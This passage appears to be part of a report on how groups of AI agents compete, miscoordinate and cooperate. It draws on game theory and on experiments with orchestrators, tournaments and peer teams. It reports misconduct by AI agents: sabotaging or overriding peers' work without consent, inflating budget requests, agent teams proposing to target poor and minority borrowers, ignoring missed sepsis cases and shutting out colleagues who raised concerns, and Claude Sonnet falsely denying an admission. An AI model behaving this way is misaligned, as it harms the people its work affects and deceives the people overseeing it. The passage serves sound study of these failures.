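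The main objection to the claim that competition needs opposed interests is that mistaken suspicion can also cause it. Suppose A and B maintain the same program, and each can either leave the other's access alone or lock the other out. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B leaves A's access alone | B locks A out |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves B's access alone** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A locks B out** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

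Both agents like mutual restraint best. Suppose A expects B to lock it out with probability q. A's expected payoff is then 4(1 − q) from restraint and 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q, from locking B out, so locking B out is better whenever q is above one half. Two agents that each think an attack more likely than not will therefore attack each other, and each will get 1 instead of 4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

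A defender of the argument can reply that these interests are partly opposed, because an agent that attacks alone gets 3 while its victim gets 0. If both agents had the same payoff in every cell, an agent that knew its partner shared the objective could never gain at the partner's expense by attacking it. That is correct, but the agents also have to know that they share the objective. If A mistakes B for an intruder, it may lock B out to protect a goal that B shares. A is then competing by the definition above, because, as far as A can tell, B wants something else and A gains by stopping it.

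One could call this miscoordination instead, because it would end if A received a message it believed. But A has little reason to believe messages from a suspected intruder. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents sometimes agreed to a truce once they recognised that the others were following different instructions. Their goals really were incompatible, though, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of suspicion alone.

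A shared objective rules out competition if the agents actually pursue it, if its wording doesn't refer to each agent's own task, and if each agent knows that the others pursue it.

### Three test cases

Suppose that A cancels B's job, which was worth 2 to the group, and uses the freed budget for its own job, which is worth 5. Total output rises by 3, but A has still competed with B, because A gained the budget that B lost. The case is realistic, since Paliskara and colleagues found that episodes in which agents interfered with peers' jobs without consent usually scored higher than the others. If B had agreed to give up the budget, perhaps in return for a later slot, they would have cooperated. If A had given the budget to a third agent's more valuable job and gained nothing for its own, A would have overstepped its role without competing. An observer can't distinguish these cases from the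 group's total alone, and also needs to know what each agent was pursuing, who received the budget and whether B consented.

Suppose two agents overwrite each other's edits by accident, like the two developers in the earlier example who wanted different changes to the same line. They aren't competing, because neither gains from the other's loss and each would have made the same edit if it had been working alone. If agent A then discovers what happened and restores its own version, knowing that this deletes B's feature, it has begun to compete. The second overwrite may look just like the first in the file's history, so telling them apart requires A's context at the time of the edit.

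Finally, rival sellers may stop undercutting each other. They then compete less, but if prices stay high, customers pay more and the sellers are colluding. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with the same costs can also reach the same price by undercutting each other until nobody can go lower. To tell the difference, an observer has to compare the price with the cost and see what happens when one seller cuts its price. Anthropic's sellers matched one another's prices to the penny even without a private channel.

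### Telling drift from a single clash

Competitive drift is a sustained rise in how often agents compete when they have the chance, so a single clash, even a severe one, doesn't qualify. To measure drift, an observer needs a rule for which acts to count. Kanchi counts an act as a violation if the platform permitted it, the agent wasn't the assigned owner of the resource, and the act changed that resource. A program can apply this rule to the logs without inferring the agent's intent.

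The rule does not cover harm that an agent does through its own resources. In Kanchi's second environment, two agents each had a security incident to resolve and needed the same escalation slot, which went to the more severe incident. An agent could keep its peer out of the slot by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, without touching the peer's. The observer therefore also has to compare each agent's result with what was achievable. If both agents played fair, they could resolve both incidents with two rounds to spare, so any missed deadline was avoidable.

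Harmful acts should be counted each week as a share of opportunities, since the raw count may double just because the group has grown. A one-week jump in the rate, such as 2%, 2%, 12%, 2%, 2%, is a clash. A steady rise, such as 2%, 4%, 7%, 11%, 15%, would suggest drift. Ma and colleagues use a similar test for debates that wander off topic. They measure how similar each answer is to the topic and check whether the similarity changes with the round number.

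Agents' messages can become competitive before their actions do. In *The Energy Society*, agents rarely spent a turn on sabotage, since that meant giving up a chance to earn energy. But in the competitive version, they more often recommended plans that would make agents collide, and some asked the others for donations.

A rising failure rate can have causes other than competition. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), warns that one agent's error can spread through a tightly coupled group and that its origin can then be hard to find. Ten failures caused by one wrong file count as one event, so the observer has to trace each failure to its source.

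Miscoordination is another possible cause, and an experiment can test for it by changing what the agents know without changing their interests. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services, and up to eight requests could succeed. Each agent received a random number, which was either the same for everyone in its group or different for each member. Both conditions used the same prompts and, across all groups, the same set of numbers. Groups whose members had different numbers wasted less capacity. Rivalry can't explain that difference, because the agents' interests were the same in both conditions.

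The observer can also change only the incentives, as Kanchi did by switching from relative to individual rewards. If the harmful acts stop, the incentive was probably driving them. Hao and colleagues measure such incentives by the deviation gain, the most an agent could add to its expected payoff by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. In the test-server game, it is 2 for each agent when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. A deviation gain of zero therefore doesn't show that a group is cooperating, since the group may already have settled into mutual defection.

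When an agent's objective is unclear, testing what it values can help. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), a model allocates points between itself and a peer, learns whether it is ahead or behind, and chooses again. If it gives up its own points to reduce the peer's, its local objective probably includes relative standing, regardless of its instructions.

Finally, the order of events can show whether agents are responding to one another. If B is more likely to harm A just after A has harmed B, competition may be causing more competition. But copies of a model can also change their behavior together without retaliating. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. A hundred copies in one run therefore aren't a hundred independent observations, and the observer needs repeated runs to tell whether a rise in competition is typical.

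## Central control and how it can turn competitive

An orchestrator can prevent many clashes, for example by giving two agents separate files. But its decisions also give agents things to compete for, such as budget and credit.

### An orchestrated run, step by step

Cursor, whose engineers replaced equal agents with planners and workers, used its agents to build a web browser in a run of about a week. The engineers changed the agent system's design several times, and Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the version they settled on.

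A root planner starts the run by reading the user's instructions and examining the current code. It then writes specific tasks, such as laying out text or loading images, but writes no code itself. If part of the project is too big for one planner, the root planner creates a subplanner that is responsible for that part and can create subplanners of its own. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls a system centralised when one agent collects the results and directs all the others, and hierarchical when several levels share control. Cursor's system is hierarchical, but it is still a form of central control because every task comes from a planner.

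The next step is matching each task to a worker. Cursor's workers pick up tasks themselves, and the planner isn't told which worker has which task. In other systems, the controller assigns the tasks. For example, in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent divided a program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders.

A Cursor worker then does its task in its own context and on its own copy of the code, without communicating with other workers. This keeps its context short, but it also means the worker won't know about a requirement the planner left out of the task unless it happens to find it in the code.

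A worker can check its work by running tests, and another agent can review the result. In a later version of the system, Cursor tried one reviewer that saw the worker's full transcript, one that saw only its output and one that saw only the code. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, no single reviewer caught everything, but together they were more reliable.

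Integration combines the workers' changes into one program. After Cursor removed the agent that resolved conflicts, the workers merged their own changes. In the later version, a neutral agent steps in when two changes conflict.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to stop or make a new plan. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner a report, called a handoff, that covers what it did, where it departed from the task and any concerns. The planner then fetches the latest code and decides whether to create more tasks. An earlier version left this decision to a judge at the end of each cycle. That was too rigid, because every cycle had to wait for the slowest worker, and agents that had gone in a bad direction couldn't change direction until the next cycle.

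### What central control buys and what it costs

A planner can compare all the tasks. It can postpone work on buttons until the text layout exists, or assign a hard problem that workers would otherwise avoid. Because results pass through the planner, it can also stop one worker's mistake before others build on it.

Separating planning from execution can save money too. Cursor had its later system rebuild SQLite, a database program, from the manual alone. The Decoder reports that the job cost $5,153 when Claude Opus 4.8 did the planning and coding, but $1,339 when Opus planned and a cheaper model wrote the code, with comparable results.

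Appointing a controller doesn't guarantee these benefits. Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game. In one version, it named one agent the "CEO" in the prompt and told the rest to take assignments from it. This made little difference, and the games were bad in every version.

The most obvious drawback of central control is a bottleneck. If a worker needs w minutes for a task and the controller needs c minutes to check the result, one controller can keep at most w/c workers busy. With 30-minute tasks and one-minute checks, the limit is 30 workers, and any others wait. Cursor's browser run peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour, which would have given a single checker 3.6 seconds for each. Cursor says its later system peaked at around 1,000 commits a second. Subplanners add checking capacity, but then no single agent sees all the work in detail.

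Strict checks can also make workers get in one another's way. When Cursor required every commit to be completely correct, one small error could halt the whole system. Lin reports that many workers then left their own tasks to fix the same error and interfered with each other's changes. The engineers decided to accept a small, steady error rate, and Lin suggests having an agent fix the errors in a separate copy of the code before release.

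A second drawback is that summaries lose information. If each summary keeps 80% of the relevant details, a report that passes through three levels keeps about half of them (0.8³ = 0.512). Real losses may be worse, because a worker is most likely to leave out details that don't matter for its own task, and those may be the ones another worker needs.

The controller is also a single point of failure. At one stage, Cursor had a single agent plan, research, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the job was finished. It sometimes went idle, did the workers' jobs itself or declared the project complete too early. Lin thinks that it had too many roles at once. A poor plan can do just as much damage as an overloaded planner. An early version of the browser had a design that couldn't grow into a full one, so every worker was building on the same mistake. (Lin blames the original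 instructions for this.)

### Scoring workers on their own tasks

The simplest way to judge workers is to score each one on its own task. Suppose worker A writes a search function and worker B writes the display, and the finished program can use 8 gigabytes of memory. A's tests reward speed, so A stores a large index that takes up 6 gigabytes. B's display needs 4 gigabytes and only 2 are left, so it fails. A has gained the memory that B lost, which makes this competition even though both workers have the same controller. If the controller had tested the two parts together, it could have rejected A's version.

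A local score can make agents compete only when something they need is scarce. Kanchi's agents never interfered with a peer's release when each was scored only on its own release, and interfering wouldn't have raised their scores.

Local scores can also lead agents to withhold help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) describes agents that needed information from one another and could share it without losing anything. A payment of $1,000 for each truthful message, a tenth of the value of a task, more than doubled the performance of OpenAI's o3 and improved that of GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 by 50–80%. These models were evidently able to share information but often had not done so. They may have been trying to beat the other agents, or the payment may have drawn their attention to a step they were neglecting.

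### Shared rewards and Holmström's result

The controller could instead reward everyone for the joint result. In "Moral Hazard in Teams" (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström analyzed a team that has to divide its own output among its members. Each worker i chooses an effort aᵢ that nobody else can observe and bears its cost. Everyone can see the joint output x, and worker i receives a share sᵢ(x), with the shares adding up to exactly x. Holmström proved that no way of dividing the output makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium.

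The reasoning is simplest when the shares change smoothly with output:

1. Effort is efficient when a little more of it would add exactly as much to output as it costs.
2. A worker that bears the full cost of its effort will go that far only if it receives the full value of the extra output, so sᵢ′(x) = 1.
3. Because the shares always add up to x, the values of sᵢ′(x) for all the workers add up to 1.
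4. With two or more workers, they can't all equal 1.

Suppose output is the sum of the workers' efforts, and an effort of a reduces a worker's payoff by a²/2. The efficient effort is 1 per worker. If n workers split the output equally, each maximises a/n − a²/2 and chooses a = 1/n. Eight workers then produce a total of 1, the same as one worker would produce alone if it kept all its output.

Holmström's remedy is an outsider who pays the workers only if their output reaches the efficient level, and keeps the output otherwise. Any worker that slacks off then loses its entire payment. A controller could play this role, but the scheme is harsh when output depends partly on luck, because a failure despite full effort leaves every worker unpaid.

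The result applies to AI agents only in part. They have something like a cost of effort if using time and tokens lowers their reward or uses up their budget. But a training reward is just a number, so a developer can give each of eight agents the full team score without dividing it. Then sᵢ′(x) = 1 for every agent, and the proof no longer applies. It still applies if the agents must divide a limited reward, such as next week's computing budget.

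Giving everyone the team score makes it hard to identify during training which actions helped, because each agent's reward also depends on what seven others did. Difference rewards address this problem by estimating how much worse the team would have done without a given agent. Holmström's workers free-ride but don't compete, since none of them gains from another's loss. But a controller that tries to stop free-riding by comparing workers with each other can introduce competition.

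### Tournaments and sabotage

A controller can often tell which of two programs is better without being able to say how good either one is. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analysed rewards of this kind in "Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts" (1981). In their model, each worker's output is its effort plus luck. The worker with the higher output receives W₁ and the other receives W₂. When two equal workers compete, each chooses the effort a at which

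C′(a) = (W₁ − W₂) g(0).

C′(a) is the cost of a little more effort, and g(0) is the chance that the contest is close enough for that effort to decide it. Effort rises with the gap between the prizes and falls as luck plays a larger role. With the right gap, workers who don't mind risk work as hard as they would if they received the full value of what they produced. Ranking also cancels out luck that affects both workers equally, such as a slow server.

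The workers in this model can change only their own output. But the ranking depends on the difference between the two outputs, so reducing a rival's output by one unit would help a worker as much as adding one unit to its own. In "Pay Equality and Industrial Politics" (1989), Lazear analyzed what happens when workers can harm each other, and argued for smaller pay gaps in that case.

Suppose A and B each have a 0.5 chance of winning a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. A saboteur gives up 0.1 to move 0.3 of winning probability from the victim to itself. If both sabotage, the shifts in probability cancel out, but each still loses 0.1. The first number in each cell is A's expected payoff.

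| | B doesn't sabotage | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't sabotage** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.7 |
| **A sabotages** | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Sabotage raises A's payoff from 0.5 to 0.7 if B leaves A alone, and from 0.2 to 0.4 if B sabotages A. A gains 0.2 in either case, and so does B, so both sabotage and each gets 0.4 instead of 0.5. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and the real loss is larger than the table shows because the controller also gets damaged work.

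A smaller prize or more contestants can remove the motive for sabotage. If the prize is worth W, sabotage is worthwhile only when 0.3W is greater than 0.1, so the prize must be worth more than one third. If eight equal workers compete for the prize, eliminating one rival raises each remaining worker's chance only from 1/8 to 1/7, or by about 0.018, which isn't worth a cost of 0.1.

Checking for sabotage also helps. Suppose the controller catches each saboteur with probability p, disqualifies it and gives the prize to the other worker, or to nobody if it catches both. Sabotage against an honest rival is then worth 0.8(1 − p) − 0.1. When p is above one quarter, this is less than the 0.5 that honesty is worth, and honesty is the better choice whatever the rival does.

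Agents can improve a relative score by hiding their work as well as by sabotaging others. Anderson expects that agents doing automated research might obscure their contributions if others can see their work and take credit for it. This argument is based on incentives, not measurements. If it is right, such a contest would slow the spread of useful findings and harm the group even if no agent touched another's files.

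### Contention for budgets and files

A controller usually has to rely on the workers to report what they need. Suppose it divides $100 between workers A and B in proportion to their requests. If B asks for $50, A gets $50 by asking for $50 but about $67 by asking for $100. B has the same incentive. If the controller accepts requests of up to $100, both will ask for $100 and get $50 each. That does no harm if their needs are equal, but if A needs $70 and B only $30, A can't finish its task while B has money to spare.

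This competition undermines the main advantage of central control, because the controller can't set priorities if every worker exaggerates its requests. Hao and colleagues describe a standard remedy from game theory, in which payments or penalties make honest reporting an equilibrium. The controller could, for example, deduct unspent money from a worker's score.

Workers can contend for the same files even when none of them is trying to gain anything. In The Decoder's account of the SQLite test, Cursor compared its later system with an older one that also used planners and workers. In two hours with the Grok 4.5 model, the older system made 68,000 commits, about 70 times as many as the later one, but most of its work was wasted. It had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, compared with fewer than 1,000 for the later system. One file in the older system's run had 7,771 conflicts involving 1,173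 agents, while the most contested file in the later run had 47 conflicts.

Planners therefore didn't prevent contention. The new system also had shared design documents, a neutral agent to handle conflicts and an outside agent that split up oversized files. Cursor introduced these changes together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered most. It also doesn't show that any worker was trying to gain an advantage over the others, and most of the conflicts may have been miscoordination.

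### Two controllers with one pool of workers

Cursor's engineers also found that two planners, unaware of each other, sometimes built the same idea in different places. The older SQLite run ended up with three separate packages for handling SQL, the language of database queries. The shared design documents were meant to prevent this kind of miscoordination. The Decoder reports that it was harder to manage planners that knew about each other and blocked each other with competing edits. That is closer to competition, because each planner could get its own design into the program by keeping the other's out.

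Planners can also compete for workers. Suppose two planners, P and Q, share ten workers. Each planner has ten one-hour tasks, two of which are urgent. The workers take urgent tasks first and otherwise choose at random. If both planners label their tasks honestly, all four urgent tasks start immediately, and each planner gets five workers on average. If Q labels all ten of its tasks urgent, there are 12 tasks labeled urgent for ten workers. Q then gets about 8.3 workers on average and P about 1.7. P can respond by doing the same, which brings each planner back to an average of five workers. But all 20 tasks are then labeled urgent, so a task that really is urgent has an even chance of waiting an hour.

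A root planner can settle such disputes if both planners answer to it. This is harder when they belong to different companies. Even a cooperative worker can't help much if the two planners give it incompatible orders. Anthropic put the three Claude copies in a similar position, although without a shared controller, when it told them to convert one program into different languages, and they sabotaged each other's work.

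### When workers neglect a shared goal

Orchestrated groups can do harm even when no agent has a reason to compete. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups running the same model on 12 tasks. Ten tasks involved writing a consulting proposal and two involved writing a program. In each task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical constraint.

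In one task, a bank wanted to make 25% more profit from its loans, and its data showed that the most profitable customers were often poorer households and minorities. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target them and proposed fairer products instead. Its proposal scored 7 out of 7 for ethics but 2 for business value. A group of agents proposed targeting low-income areas and preparing documents to defend the practice. That proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

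Overall, groups of Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22% of the difference in the consulting tasks. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals also found the groups' work less ethical, scoring it 0.38 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

Transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, often ignored the ethical side of the proposal. They didn't respond when other agents raised concerns, and later stopped emailing the agents who had raised them. In a task to build a news recommender, one agent devised a strategy that would have promoted as much misinformation as possible. The reviewing agent had written a more balanced method itself but still approved the strategy.

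The effect varied by model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consulting tasks shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in the news task it stayed at about 0.142. The two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. Shen and colleagues also tested 90 different consulting groups and found that structure made little difference, though groups with a hierarchy or a central hub scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. The ethical failures therefore seem to come from dividing the work among agents rather than specifically from having a controller.

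Srinivasan and colleagues studied the cause more closely, using their manager and eight coders. The manager could assign modules but couldn't exchange messages with the coders during the work, and the coders couldn't message each other. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less.

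It was impossible to meet both the safety goal and the budget. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases that the program caught. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 people and missing at least half of the cases.

| Model | Team's safety score compared with a single agent's (percentage points) |
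|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 |

The more capable models had the largest gaps on this task, but not on every task. In a similar test with a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. The term comes from social psychology experiments, which found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others could help. A model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents did. When teams noticed the harm, they were also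 more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Among runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 3.9 points, so the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them at random. In the news task, the same behaviours accounted for 16% of the gap, and that result wasn't statistically reliable.

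In both sets of experiments, agents neglected a shared goal rather than competing with each other. Srinivasan and colleagues gave no agent an opposing goal, and Shen and colleagues deliberately left out groups whose members compete. A coder that ignored missed sepsis cases gained nothing at another coder's expense. Some of Shen and colleagues' agents stopped emailing the ones that objected, which was the closest thing to a clash, but they had no reward for shutting anyone out.

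There is very little direct evidence of rivalry under one controller. The closest case is Cursor's planners, which made competing edits, but the account comes from the company and doesn't say how often this happened or establish what either planner was trying to achieve. Kanchi measured deliberate interference under relative rewards, but between two agents on a shared platform with no orchestrator. The tournament model is still mostly a prediction for orchestrated groups. Workers may even be too willing to go along with one another. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents, including during the attack on Hugging Face.

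### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many changes to their teams. In one, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to edit any file. In another, the manager wrote safety requirements for the whole program before dividing the work. The table shows the gain in safety score over an unmodified team, in percentage points averaged across the five models. It also includes a single agent for comparison.

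| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

(The gains for the group chat on sepsis and the safety lead on news weren't statistically reliable.)

Combining the lead and the document worked best, but with Opus 4.6 the team still scored 8 points below a single agent on the news task. The lead made the team more likely to test the program and fix the problems it found. The document barely changed those behaviours, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious within their own modules.

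Reviews by the manager, the other coders or separate reviewers didn't reliably close the gap, even when they focused on safety. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety and should fix any problem, even in another coder's module. That didn't reliably work either, although it gave all eight coders much the same duty as the safety lead. A single lead may work better because it can't assume another agent will do the job.

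A safety lead remedies neglect but could backfire in a tournament. If the lead were competing with the other coders for a prize, it could easily sabotage them by using its permission to edit any file.

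## Peer cooperation and how it breaks down

Peers have no manager to appoint a safety lead, so they have to decide among themselves who does what. When one of them lets the group down, only the others can respond.

### Messages and shared task lists

The simplest way for peers to coordinate is to tell each other what they plan to do, as in the earlier message about returning a list. A shared task list, like the folder where Carlini's copies claimed tasks, takes fewer messages. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) describes a version for long programming jobs. In it, agents claim tasks from a queue, see what their peers are working on, and correct earlier findings by adding to a shared record.

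When agents choose their own tasks, one that finishes early can claim another, so a slow agent delays the group less than it would if a controller had assigned every task in advance. But the agents also spend more effort on messages and are more likely to edit the same file at once. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) predicted these problems from research on distributed computing, which deals with dividing work among many machines. They then observed both problems in teams of up to five agents that chose their own programming tasks.

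Even perfect coordination can't speed up work that has to happen in sequence. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel, Amdahl's law says that n agents can finish it at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast as one agent. For five agents, the limit is 3.6 when p = 0.9 but only 1.2 when p = 0.2. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this with tasks they had assigned in advance, so that the agents had little to coordinate. On the most parallel projects, teams running GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash still fell short of the limit. Projects made up mostly of dependent steps gained almost nothing from extra agents.

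A task list can also leave gaps between the tasks. If one agent claims the database and another claims the login page, neither has claimed the job of making them work together. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that an agent that delegates part of its task should stay responsible for the result. Task performance with this approach was up to 18.7 points higher than in other systems, both with and without a controller. The safety lead in the sepsis experiment probably helped for a similar reason.

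### Bidding for tasks

With a plain task list, the first agent to claim a task gets it, whether or not it is the best choice. Bidding lets the group compare candidates. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, set out a procedure that designers still use. The example is a simulated network of sensors and computers that maps road traffic:

1. Node 25 has computing power but no sensors, so it announces that it needs signal data. The announcement specifies who may bid (nodes with sensors in a certain area), what a bid must contain (the node's position and a list of its sensors) and a deadline.
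2. Each eligible node may receive several such announcements. It ranks them by distance and, just before the nearest one's deadline, sends a bid. Node 42 bids with three sensors, S1, S2 and T1.
3. Node 25 chooses a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. It awards node 42 a contract to supply data from S1 and S2.
4. Node 42 does the work and reports back. If it fails, node 25 can announce the task again.

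Smith calls node 25 the manager and node 42 the contractor, but only for this task. Node 42 could split its task and put the parts out to bid, which would make it a manager too. Each contract therefore sets up central control over a single task, within a group that has no overall controller.

The procedure can go wrong even when every node behaves well. Bids are binding, and a node may have several outstanding at once. If it wins two contracts, one has to wait, perhaps while another suitable node sits idle. The delay is miscoordination because no node gains from it.

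*LLM-X* (2026) uses much the same sequence for personal assistants that run on language models. One agent calls for proposals, others make offers, and the first accepts or rejects them. But a language-model agent often has to base its bid on its own chance of success, which is harder to report than a list of sensors. In *Agora* (2026), for example, a bid is the agent's adjusted confidence that it can do the task minus a penalty for price and delay.

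Mistakes in that estimate can send the task to the wrong agent. Suppose a contractor receives a price b if its bug fix works and pays a $2 penalty if it doesn't. With a running cost of c and a chance of success p, it breaks even when pb = c + 2(1 − p), so its lowest acceptable price is

b = (c + 2(1 − p)) / p.

Two agents bid, and the lower bid wins. Each actually has a 60% chance of success, but agent A believes its own chance is 90%.

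| Agent | Running cost | Believed chance | Bid | Bid with the real chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | 90% | $0.33 | $1.50 |
| B | $0.02 | 60% | $1.37 | $1.37 |

A wins the job, although B is just as likely to succeed and costs less to run. This is miscoordination if A honestly overrates itself, but competition if A exaggerates to take the job from B.

The formula comes from *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026), which asked six models to forecast their results on 93 real programming tasks. The models solved between 75% and 81% of the tasks, but their average forecasts ranged from 61% to 93%. They also badly underestimated how much text they would process. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for instance, forecast about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

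Fradkin and Krishnan then turned the forecasts into bids and compared each bid with a randomly drawn maximum price. Gemini, the most overconfident model, won 85% of these auctions and earned the most, because it could do most of the tasks. GPT-5.2 was just as capable but underestimated its abilities. It won only 5% of the auctions and earned $0.006 per task, when it could have earned $0.385 with perfect knowledge of its abilities. Underconfidence therefore cost more than overconfidence here, though overconfidence would presumably cost more on harder tasks. Showing the models their past results improved their forecasts but left average profits about the same. Newer models may forecast better, but a designer who wants agents to bid should check their forecasts first.

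### Voting and consensus

Peers also have to agree on answers, which they often do by discussing a question and voting. Voting helps most when agents make independent mistakes. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

Discussion should help when each agent knows something the others don't. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates, Xavier and Yasmin. All four know the same three facts in Xavier's favour. Each also knows one fact in Yasmin's favour that the others don't know, and those four facts together outweigh the three in Xavier's favour. Every agent would choose Xavier on its own evidence, so the group picks Yasmin only if the agents share their private facts and take them seriously.

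Anthropic tested groups of four agents on choices of this type, with 400 episodes per model. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models were right only 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Choosing at random would have been right 50% of the time, so in most groups the shared evidence led agents to vote for the wrong option. An agent can cause this failure by not mentioning its fact, or by mentioning it and then giving way once the others seem to agree. This is miscoordination, since every agent was trying to find the better option.

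Discussion can also lead a group to abandon a belief that it has good evidence for. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents running different models share a group chat and work towards common goals. In one game, each agent secretly rolled a die every day and became a saboteur if it rolled a one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced timestamped logs of the message, but Sonnet kept denying it, and the agent that had first noticed the admission apologised for spreading unverified information.

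The saboteurs' task was to hide references to eggs in a program, and the same group voted out GPT-5 after a DeepSeek model mistook untidy indentation in its code for one. Sonnet's denial was competitive, because the game had given it an opposing goal, but the vote against GPT-5 was a shared mistake. The Village isn't a controlled experiment, so these cases show that such failures can happen but not how often.

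### Why a shared goal doesn't make planning easy

Peers with identical interests still face a problem that a single controller doesn't. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues analysed it in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002). In their model, two agents act in a series of steps. At each step, each makes its own observation and chooses an action. The two actions together affect what happens next and earn one shared reward. A plan tells an agent what to do after every sequence of observations it might make. The computational problem is to decide whether any pair of plans earns at least a given amount on average.

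When one controller sees the whole situation, a computer can solve the planning problem in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method can solve every case when two agents observe different things. This holds whether or not P equals NP, because they showed that the problem is at least as hard as any in the class NEXP, some of which provably have no polynomial-time solution. If NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as researchers believe but haven't proved, the worst cases take longer than exponential time.

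The proof uses a tiling puzzle. A square board might have a billion squares along each side, with a few types of tile and rules about which types may lie next to each other. The two agents are each told one randomly chosen square and must name a tile for it without knowing the other's square. They lose if their answers break the rules, for example if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match. A controller that was given both squares would only have to find two compatible tiles. The separate agents can be sure of success only if they agreed beforehand on a tiling of the whole board, and finding one can be extremely hard.

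Agents could avoid much of this difficulty by sharing everything they observe at every step, which would put them close to the position of a single controller. In practice, messages take time and fill up the agents' contexts. The proof rules out a fast method that finds the best plan for every group of peers. It doesn't predict how often real groups fail, because it concerns the best possible plan in the worst case.

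### Eighty agents building a game

Anthropic tested how well large groups coordinate by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build the fantasy game mentioned earlier. The agents worked for 12 hours. Each had its own virtual computer, and all of them shared a discussion forum and a code repository.

Besides the version with a "CEO", Anthropic tried one prompt that only told agents to form teams and another that specified the kinds of team, such as programming, artistic direction and play testing. Neither specifying the teams nor appointing a CEO made much difference. The games ran too fast or too slow for people to play comfortably, and their interfaces were baffling.

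The groups differed in how well they combined their code. To change the shared program, an agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of edits that the group can merge. As groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, they merged a smaller share of their requests, and the drop was steepest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 requests respectively but merged few of them. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

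Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their requests, but largely by working separately. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score, which is zero for an agent that never works on a file with anyone else and close to one for an agent that mostly makes small contributions to others' files. The typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with fairly high code sharing.

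A high merge rate can therefore mean either that agents coordinate well or that they have divided the work so that they need little coordination. Keeping to separate files makes sense when the parts are independent. In a game, though, the map, characters and combat have to work together, so someone has to make sure they do.

Similarity between agents also caused trouble. In an early version, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate line of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". As far as the published results show, these were coordination failures, because the agents shared one project and nothing rewarded an agent for getting its own code into the game at another's expense.

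### How repetition sustains cooperation

When interests do conflict, peers can punish an agent that takes advantage of the rest, even without a manager, if they expect to meet it again.

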